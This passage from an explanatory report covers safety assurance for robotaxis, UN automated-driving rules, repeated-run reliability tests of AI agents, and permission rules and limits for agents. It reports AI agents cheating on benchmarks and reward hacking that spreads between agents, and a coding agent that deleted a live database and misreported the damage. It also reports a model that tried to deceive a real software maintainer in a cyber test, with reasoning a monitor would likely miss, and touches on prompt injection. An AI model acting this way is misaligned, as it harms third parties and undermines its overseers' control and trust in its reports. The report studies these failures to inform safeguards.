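| Driving performance | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; compliance with road rules; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users; high-severity situations |
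| Known problems | Cautious severity estimates for bugs; risk management |
| After release | Field safety |

Some of these criteria directly concern predictability. For road rules, Waymo's staff translate the law into testable requirements, and the software must reach minimum scores across groups of scenarios. For the rules it prioritizes, Waymo also predicts how the cars will perform per mile or per encounter and compares this with a target. Staff also review a sample of individual events.

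The August 2025 release presumably passed this review despite its school-bus fault. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had no target for stopping at school buses, had a loose one, or didn't trigger the fault in its tests.

The criterion on impeded progress covers cars that slow down or stop improperly, including stranded cars that somebody has to retrieve. Waymo sets target rates for stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, trips the car cannot finish, and collisions that such stops might cause. An average rate does not show whether failures happen at the same time. A fleet with 1,000 improper stops a year has the same annual rate whether they occur about three times a day or all in one evening. Waymo considers the planned fleet size when setting these targets, but Favarò and colleagues do not discuss many cars stopping at once.

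Waymo checks how well its tests cover the foreseeable ways someone could be badly hurt. In these situations, it looks at whether the car collides and whether it helped cause the danger. Staff also rate bugs by the worst injury they could plausibly cause, so averaging does not hide a rare but dangerous fault.

After release, Waymo monitors the fleet for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service. Extra monitoring during the roll-out shows whether the cars behave as predicted in the review. This tests predictability directly, but it happens after the public has started sharing the road with the new software.

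Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and their criterion on high-severity situations has the letter X in place of a percentage. They argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets.

### Who approves a release

At Waymo, each evaluation method has an owner who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The company's Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

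The board weighs the twelve results together, and no criterion has formal priority. It does not add them into one score because Waymo considers a full numerical sum of such different risks impossible for now. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

The board can also approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding denser fog from the operating domain, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's mileage or allowing fewer miles in a less familiar city. Suppose engineers can show only that a release causes fewer than 0.4 serious crashes per million miles, about twice the human benchmark. Capping it at 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes below 0.2 while they collect more evidence. The cap limits the harm if the forecast is wrong, but it does not reduce the risk per mile.

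### What TÜV SÜD audited

In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD completed audits of two Waymo programmes, one for its safety case and one for remote assistance. According to Waymo, the auditors read the policies for creating claims, choosing evidence and managing the safety case, and interviewed staff to check that people followed them. They concluded that the safety case programme satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases, and the guidance of AVSC, an industry consortium.

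The auditors reviewed training and working practices for remote assistance and spent several days on site. They found that the policies and practices followed another AVSC guideline. TÜV SÜD had earlier evaluated Waymo's programme for working with emergency services.

All of these audits examined processes. Waymo's account mentions no independent check of a crash rate or a test score, and no verdict from TÜV SÜD on whether the cars are safe enough. A well-run process can still fail. The remote worker in Michigan gave a wrong answer about a school bus in January 2026, and answers came too slowly during the San Francisco power cut. An audit of training and practices is useful evidence that such failures are not routine, but it can't show how often they will happen or how the system copes with a sudden surge of requests.

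### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. They have similar content but different legal effects.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in the 1998 agreement behind the regulation, including the United States, are expected to start incorporating all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing.

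UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The June vote did not bring it into force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on July 30, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. That would be the end of January 2027, which matches the January date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

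UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describe the main duties of manufacturers:

- They need an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and handling risks throughout the system's life.
- They have to test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that their simulators are credible.
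- They must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
- They have to monitor the cars in service and report serious events, and the cars must record safety-relevant data.

The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but Sidley notes that the draft rules set no single performance threshold. At a March meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The European Union already had approval rules that combine test scenarios with checks on the manufacturer's safety management.

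Assessors can run their own tests. Draft guidance logged by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) allows them to choose scenarios inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it. They may use simulation and may draw on the manufacturer's safety case when choosing what to test. Using the safety case lets them check its most important claims, but an assessor who relies on it too heavily may overlook the same situations the manufacturer did.

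Countries are also writing their own rules. China's mandatory standard, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 2027.

### Predictable behaviour and the safe stop

Earlier guidelines from the European Commission state that an automated vehicle "shall have a predictable and careful behaviour" and interact appropriately with other road users. The UN regulation addresses predictability partly through a clause on unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains that normal driving, such as joining a motorway from a slip road or waiting to turn across traffic, does not break this rule even when others have to adjust their speed.

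The clause would presumably cover a car that keeps braking for no reason. It is less clear whether it covers a car that causes no delay but leaves pedestrians unsure what it will do. Japan has proposed a lamp that shows when a car is driving itself, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 70% of people surveyed in four countries favoured making automated driving visible from outside. However, the lamp would not show pedestrians whether the car is about to move.

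The drafters have also discussed how predictable other road users are to the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes a proposal to extend the definition of "other road user" to animals. The safety case would then have to allow for children and animals, which cannot be expected to respond predictably to signals or traffic rules. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

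In April, according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out a gap in the reporting rules for the safe stop, or "mitigated risk condition". A manufacturer must report a car that fails to reach this condition when necessary, but not one that reaches it and stops in an unsafe place. The regulation also does not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped in front of a fire station could therefore count as a successful fallback under this item, although a resulting crash might be reportable on other grounds.

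British papers from the autumn, also logged by GlobalAutoRegs, list open questions about how to define the safe stop and what the car must do afterwards. They also suggest possible requirements for cars that expect remote help and don't get it, and San Francisco's power cut shows the need for them.

### Objections to safety cases

A developer that writes its own safety case knows which conclusion it needs and can leave out unfavourable evidence. In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this risk of confirmation bias, citing the safety researcher Leveson, and say that publishing their method should help reduce it. According to their 2025 paper, Waymo also puts certified safety experts who did not develop or run its evaluation methods in charge of the team that writes the safety case. The methods' owners check the case for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. These checks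 should catch honest mistakes, but they do less to reassure anyone who doubts Waymo's motives, because all of these people work inside the company.

Critics can also object that a manufacturer may offer proof of good procedures in place of proof of safe driving. A partial reply is that a release has no crash statistics until it has driven many miles, so someone has to judge it on other grounds. Most of Waymo's criteria for driving performance involve predicted results, which it later checks against crashes, so it does not rely on procedures alone.

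Near misses could provide evidence about results sooner. The European Commission tested two warning signs, following distance and time to collision, on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the recordings come from human drivers, and a learned controller may crash after different warning signs.

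Waymo sets its targets in advance, but keeping them secret is harder to defend, because outsiders have to take the company's word for what the targets were and whether a release met them. Publishing every number might encourage firms to tune their software to the tests. A firm could avoid that by showing its targets and results in confidence to an auditor, who could then confirm publicly that the release had met the targets.

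Some learned controllers also make a safety case hard to write. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the car's movements. Engineers therefore cannot make separate claims about how well it detects a cyclist and how well it predicts where the cyclist will go. Japan warned in October that people may be unable to see how such a system reaches its decisions, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Yet draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs requires a root-cause analysis of any collision during testing, and evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with any causes involving its system.

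A Dutch proposal would make approval depend even more on process. Authorities would assess how a manufacturer manages its data, training and model changes, and the manufacturer would not need a new approval for each model update. That would suit companies that retrain often. But the school-bus fault arose from an update meant to improve the software, so a regulator who accepted this approach would need good evidence that the manufacturer catches such side effects itself.

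The drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029 according to GlobalAutoRegs. The provisions on safety cases are due to be discussed at a meeting in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

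### Who accepts the evidence

The people who decide whether evidence is good enough differ in what they see and in what they can do about it:

| Who decides | Main evidence | Power if unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own board | Internal test results and predictions | Stop or restrict the release |
| An auditor | Documents, interviews and site visits | Withhold confirmation |
| An approval authority under Regulation No. 185 | Safety case, audit of the management system, tests | Refuse approval |
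| The US federal regulator, NHTSA | Crash reports, complaints and investigations | Seek a recall |
| An insurer | Claims and mileage | Raise the price or refuse cover |
| A customer, such as a mobile operator | Trials on its own equipment | Refuse to buy, or keep a human in charge |

Waymo's own board sees the most evidence, but the company profits from the release. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the US federal regulator generally acts after cars are on the road. Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to satisfy an authority before then.

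Insurers lose money if they set premiums too low, so they have a financial reason to estimate risk accurately. This makes Swiss Re's joint study with Waymo more credible. An insurer can accept a system that fails unpredictably if the failures are independent and their average cost is stable, but a fault that makes a thousand cars crash on the same day is a greater risk.

Customers often don't need a formal safety case. A mobile operator can try a learned antenna tilt controller on a few cells, compare the results with those of its old rules, and switch back if they are worse. The operator also bears much of the harm from a bad decision, through complaints and lost subscribers. But a pedestrian has no contract with a robotaxi company and cannot opt out of the trial, so a regulator has to judge the evidence on the pedestrian's behalf.

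## Repeated-run measurements of AI agents

A firm choosing an AI agent can hold a trial much as a mobile operator does, by giving the agent sample tasks and counting the successes. Most published tests run each task once and report the share solved. That figure doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same tasks tomorrow, or whether anyone could have told in advance which ones it would fail. Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton, therefore ran agents built on 15 language models through the same tasks several times and scored the four properties that they count as parts of reliability:

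- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is whether the success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence forecasts its success.
- Safety is how seldom the agent breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

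Predictability here covers only the agent's forecast of its own success, and repeatability comes under consistency.

### Two agents that succeed 60% of the time

If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, the task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

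Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and each succeeds in 30 of its 50 runs. The first solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four, so p is always 1 or 0 and it scores 1.0. The second succeeds in three of its five runs on every task, so p is always 0.6 and it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

A firm that knows which six tasks the first agent can do will give it those and keep the other four. It can't divide the second agent's work this way, but the second agent is more useful if answers are easy to check. If its runs are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, at least one of five attempts succeeds 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). A firm with a dependable check, like the one on the sorting program in the Simplex example, can therefore rerun a task until an answer passes. Rerunning the first agent doesn't raise its 60% success rate. Without a check,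 the second agent is a poor choice because it gets all five runs right only 8% of the time.

Five runs per task is a small sample, and it flatters inconsistent agents. An agent with a 60% chance on every task will sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by luck, so over many tasks it scores about 0.23, not 0.04. With K runs, the expected score is

C + (1 − C)/K

where C is the score that unlimited runs would give. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online companion to the study, lists outcome consistency between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents. Corrected for luck, that range becomes roughly 0.44 to 0.84.

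The team's first formula had the opposite fault of giving zero to any task whose runs were not unanimous. Four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as an even split, whereas they score 0.36 under the current formula. Four readers spotted the mistake in the preprint.

### Scoring an agent's confidence

After each task, the testers ask the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that its answer is right. To measure calibration, they group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

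calibration = 1 − Σ (share of answers in group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Discrimination takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the success had the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines the two. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1, so that higher is better:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Here is how the first agent above, with its six successes and four failures, would score if it stated its confidence in three different ways:

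| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 90% on successes, 80% on failures | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 90% on successes, 20% on failures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

An agent that gives 60% every time has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help a firm decide which answers to check. The agent that gives 90% to its correct answers and 80% to its wrong ones is far too confident about its failures, yet a firm that noticed the pattern could accept every answer rated above 85% and send the rest to a person. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their overall score for predictability, but these two agents get almost the same Brier score. They also advise tracking calibration and discrimination separately.

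### The tests

The team used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds under written rules, and succeeds only if the customer database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. The team tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

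Each agent did every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, leaving variation from causes such as rounding and server load.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five casual versions of each request, with typos and abbreviations, for the robustness measurement. Such rewordings are hard to keep neutral. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording is about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

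The team also made tool calls fail at random, with a probability of 20%. According to the published pseudocode, the test software then retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before it passes an error to the agent. The agent would therefore see an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one error in a task with 20 calls. Almost every agent scored close to 1 on this test, but that is weak evidence about how agents cope with a tool that keeps failing.

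### Small gains over two years

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while success rates rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and near zero on GAIA, where Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but to take them in a different order. Agent builders similarly told Pan and colleagues that inconsistent planning was one reason they limited the number of steps. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

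A weak agent can also be consistent because it keeps failing. The agent with the lowest success rate on the tracker, 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models, though agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It improved on τ-bench but was still poor. For most models, keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy no more than keeping answers at random would have, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These results rest on few failures, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails the equivalent of about five of the 26 tasks.

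Rewording a request reduced agents' success more than broken tools or changed data formats did. On the tracker, scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 means no loss of success.

The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is based on the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity, so an agent can score well even when its behaviour is worrying. One agent on the tracker scores 0.98 although it broke a rule in 4% of tasks. The team leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with the other three would hide rare but serious harm.

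Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. The two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team ran each set with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. Turning off deliberate randomness may also have made the agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

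Five runs also can't establish a low failure rate. By the 3/p rule, it takes about 300 runs of a task without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, and the result would apply only to that task. Engineers usually define reliability as the chance of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined the conditions, or the mix of tasks, for a general agent.

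### Does capability bring reliability?

Two imperfect agents with the same success rate can differ in reliability as much as the pair at 60%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would be reliable, since it is automatically consistent and can truthfully claim to be certain. But they argue that improving capability doesn't remove the need to measure reliability, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep writing harder tests.

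The reply is right, but an agent's average success rate starts to guarantee consistency well before it reaches 100%. An agent with an average success rate of *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)² on outcome consistency. That minimum is 0.04 at a success rate of 60%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

The tracker's figures also show a closer link between success rate and overall reliability than the headline finding suggests. Across the 15 agents, the correlation is about 0.92, and the six most successful agents are also the six most reliable. Overall reliability's distance from a perfect score more than halves, from 0.31 to 0.13, although the rise from 0.69 to 0.87 looks small beside success rates that range from 16.7% to 80%. Part of the link comes from the formulas themselves. For example, an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate.

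More capable agents seem to be more reliable overall, but the gains are slow and some properties hardly improve. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, scored 0.63 for taking its steps in the same order across repeated runs, while an agent with a 27.6% success rate scored 0.75.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, should offer different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can give a property less weight or leave it out. The objection mainly concerns the scores for taking similar steps, because a tool that offered different ideas each time would still have perfect outcome consistency if all of them were useful.

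In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 models. It had no scores for newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the finding of small gains may not hold for the strongest agents now on sale.

### How often agents cheat

While checking its GAIA setup, the Princeton team found that agents could look up the answers. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The team closed all three routes. An agent that looks up the answers will be accurate, consistent and rightly confident, so it would score well on the reliability metrics.

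Other groups have measured cheating directly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testers ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

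| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too wide to be due to chance, but chance could easily change the order of neighbouring models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates also differ a great deal between models from the same developer, so a buyer can't assume that a good result will carry over to the next release. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal writes that the company pays for the public tests itself.

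An average over scenarios also doesn't show which scenarios the agent cheats in. An agent with a rate of 0.8% could cheat in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help buyers spot such a pattern.

The count depends on who or what checks the runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.4 had tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) in AISI's cybersecurity tests, the highest rate of five models. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, 7.8%. The models did not always admit breaking the rules when researchers asked them. This is a reason for caution about Rabanser and colleagues' confidence scores, which also come from asking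 the agent about its own work.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) built detectable shortcuts into a set of coding tasks so that software can count how often agents take them. No person or language model has to judge the runs, but agents may also find shortcuts that nobody planted.

Cheating can inflate the success rates that buyers see. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being told not to, but the 1,518 runs work out at one for each combination of model, task and set of instructions, so a small increase in a single model could be chance. Repeating the runs would show which increases were real.

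These rates describe agents working alone, and they may not hold for agents that can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Repeated runs of a single agent can't detect this effect, because each run starts without any record of what other agents did.

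## Which of these methods carry over to AI agents

Knowing how often an agent fails or cheats doesn't limit the damage when it does. Engineers use shields, fallbacks and physical limits to contain the damage when cars, networks and robots fail, and developers have begun to build versions of these safeguards for agents.

### How an agent differs from a controller

An antenna tilt controller has three possible actions, and engineers can measure the conditions its rules depend on. An AI agent can write any text or command. If it chooses from 100,000 words or word fragments, it can produce 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20, far too many for a computer to check one by one, as it could with the states of the cart near the stairs. The conditions that matter are also harder to measure. For example, deleting a file may be safe only if no colleague still needs it, and no sensor can detect that.

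Agents also face adversaries. A fraudster may try one wording after another until an agent pays out, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). This undermines the 3/p rule, which assumes that failures occur by chance. If an agent handles 3,000 ordinary requests without an error, its error rate on ordinary requests is probably below 0.1%, but someone who finds a wording that works can use it repeatedly.

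Many firms rent their model from a developer who keeps replacing it, so old test results become weaker evidence about the current model, as they do with each Waymo release. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written for a US government standards body, therefore recommends retesting at regular intervals. AI agents also often have no baseline controller to fall back on, because no simple program can do tasks such as answering an unusual complaint.

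Other differences make agents easier to control. Their payments and database changes pass through ordinary software, which can hold them before they take effect. Most office work can wait a minute, unlike steering a tractor. Many digital actions can also be undone.

### Simulated tasks

For agents, a scenario test is an invented task in a simulated workplace. One example is τ²-bench, which updates the airline test that Rabanser and colleagues used and adds a shop and a telephone company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes its scoring. Some tasks require the agent to change a customer's records correctly, while others require it to refuse a request that company policy forbids. The scoring checks the final state of the database and whether the agent's conversation meets set conditions.

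Such tests have the same coverage problem as Waymo's list of scenarios. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can build customer-service agents. One system wrote ten tests for the agent it had built, and the agent passed them all. The agent then failed two-fifths of a hidden set of tests, on parts of the policy that the ten tests did not cover. So a firm should have someone other than the agent's builder write at least some of the tests.

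### Permission rules

The closest equivalent of a shield is a permission rule, which ordinary software checks before each tool call (the agent's request to another program, such as "refund order 1182"). In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent tries to make a payment and the amount is above a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm it. The software in *Agentao* (2026) allows a call, denies it or asks a person, and it can deny some operations before checking the ordinary rules.

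Telling an agent to follow a policy is much weaker. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), customer-service agents given only instructions broke the policy at least once in 123 of 164 runs with GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models are small, and some of the rules were about how to communicate with customers, so these figures probably overstate how often a leading model would do something harmful.

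*LEANGUARD* (2026) gives an idea of how much work it takes to write the rules. The paper translates the three τ²-bench policies into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. AI wrote the first drafts, and people reviewed and corrected them. The 45 resulting rules cover 43 tools in 583 lines, which an engineer can read in a day. They include only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce, so they would not stop an agent from giving a customer bad advice. Two rules are also stricter than the original policy and can block calls that the policy allows.

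Some systems have a second language model judge each action, but that model can make mistakes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) instead presents FORGE, software that checks actions deterministically, so the same action in the same circumstances always gets the same verdict. Its rules can also trace where information came from, even when it passes between agents. A firm could use this to stop one agent from emailing out customer data that another had looked up.

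A rule also needs correct facts, as the shields for physical machines did. *NOMOS* (2026) gives the example of an airline that doesn't allow flight changes on its cheapest tickets. The software reads the ticket type from the booking system and ignores what the agent writes about it. It accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't invent a customer's consent. Each consent can be used only once. When the software blocks a call, it returns the sentence of the policy that the agent would have broken, so that the agent can try something else. Relying on customers' messages works well for consent, but they are poor evidence for a claim such as having posted a parcel back.

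Permission rules are least exact when an agent can run arbitrary commands. *Tether* (2026) considers a rule against uploading a file copied from a particular list of servers. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can refer to those tools directly. If it has a general command line, the rule can only match suspicious patterns in the text of each command, and an agent that copied the list with a short script might get past it. Replacing the command line with a few narrow tools makes the rules exact but limits the agent to what those tools can do.

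### Workflows, people and undo

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. A fixed sequence keeps an agent from skipping an identity check, though the agent can still do the check badly.

When a case doesn't fit the workflow, a person usually takes over. Agents are bad at predicting their own failures, so fixed triggers for a handover, such as a large sum of money or any mention of an injury, are safer than waiting for the agent to ask for help. Too many requests can overwhelm staff, as happened to Waymo's remote workers. Suppose a shop receives 2,000 requests a day and its agent hands over 5% of them. At six minutes each, these take ten hours of staff time. If a faulty update raises the share to 30%, they take 60 hours, and customers start to wait.

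Firms can also reverse some of an agent's actions afterwards, a fallback they don't have with a car. Princeton University calls undo mechanisms especially critical where nobody checks the output first. A firm can restore a database from a backup or hold each payment for a day before releasing it, but it can't take back a confidential email.

### Drafts before actions

In advisory mode, an agent writes a reply or proposes a payment, and a person decides whether to send it. Princeton University researchers credit this kind of review with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable. They write that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts without review.

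The usefulness of the review depends on the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. If an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, errors get through in 2% of cases. After a month of mostly good drafts, the reviewer may read less carefully and catch only 30%, which lets errors through in 7% of cases. A firm can measure the catch rate by slipping drafts with known mistakes into the queue. Careful review also takes time, as the operators of Google's cooling system found.

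### Access and spending limits

Limits on an agent's access and spending resemble the certified limits on a robot's speed and force. They work whatever the agent decides, if software outside the agent enforces them. In one set of LEANGUARD's experiments, with 199 tools, agents could read public data and the customer's own records but had no permission to change anything. This restriction prevents harmful trades, but it also prevents trades that the customer wants.

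An incident in July 2025 shows the difference between a limit and an instruction. A coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database, although the user had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told the user that the data could not be recovered, but the user restored it. Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones.

The instruction failed, and undo worked only because the user didn't rely on the agent's account of the damage. Separating the databases is the better protection, because an agent can't delete a database it can't access. Separation also hardly limits the agent's work, since an agent still building an app rarely needs to change live data.

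### The AI Security Institute incident

Limits also matter because a model's opinion of an action can be a poor guide to what it will do. In July 2026, AISI tested how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. It had left internet access on and turned some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving the maintainer. AISI noticed unusual data transfers, contained the incident within about an hour and found no real-world harm.

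In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information implying or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the attack or let it continue. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. But if left to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also included a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

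Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. These were hacking tests with safeguards off, so the rates don't apply to an agent that answers customers' emails.

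The result is still a reason not to approve an agent on the basis of good answers about what it should do. It also weakens the case for relying on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The unusual data transfers at AISI were visible regardless of the model's reasoning. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

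### Proofs about the software around an agent

If a firm relies on software outside the agent to enforce the agent's limits, that software has to work. Proving that it does used to be too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

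The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these programs end normally on every input under 64 megabytes. A proof checker called Rocq verified each proof, and the project took a few weeks. No amount of testing could cover every possible input, because a 64-megabyte file has about 512 million bits, each of which can be 0 or 1.

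The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled chip and operating system, and they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. But they make it more realistic to prove the parts of an agent system that most need proof, such as the permission check and the spending cap. The agent itself can then stay unproven, as in the Simplex architecture.

Proving something about an agent's own choices, such as that it treats customers fairly, first requires a mathematical definition of fair treatment. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing the specification and the model is now the bottleneck, although they work for a firm that sells verification and have an interest in saying so. They describe an AI system that had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI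 added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim never applies and a checker accepts it as true.

A refund rule could fail in the same way. A shop might be able to prove that its software never pays money into a closed account only because the software never marks any account as closed. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real software were almost always valid in form but matched the software's behaviour only about 46% of the time. So people still have to review what is being proved, even if they no longer write the proof.

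### A refund agent

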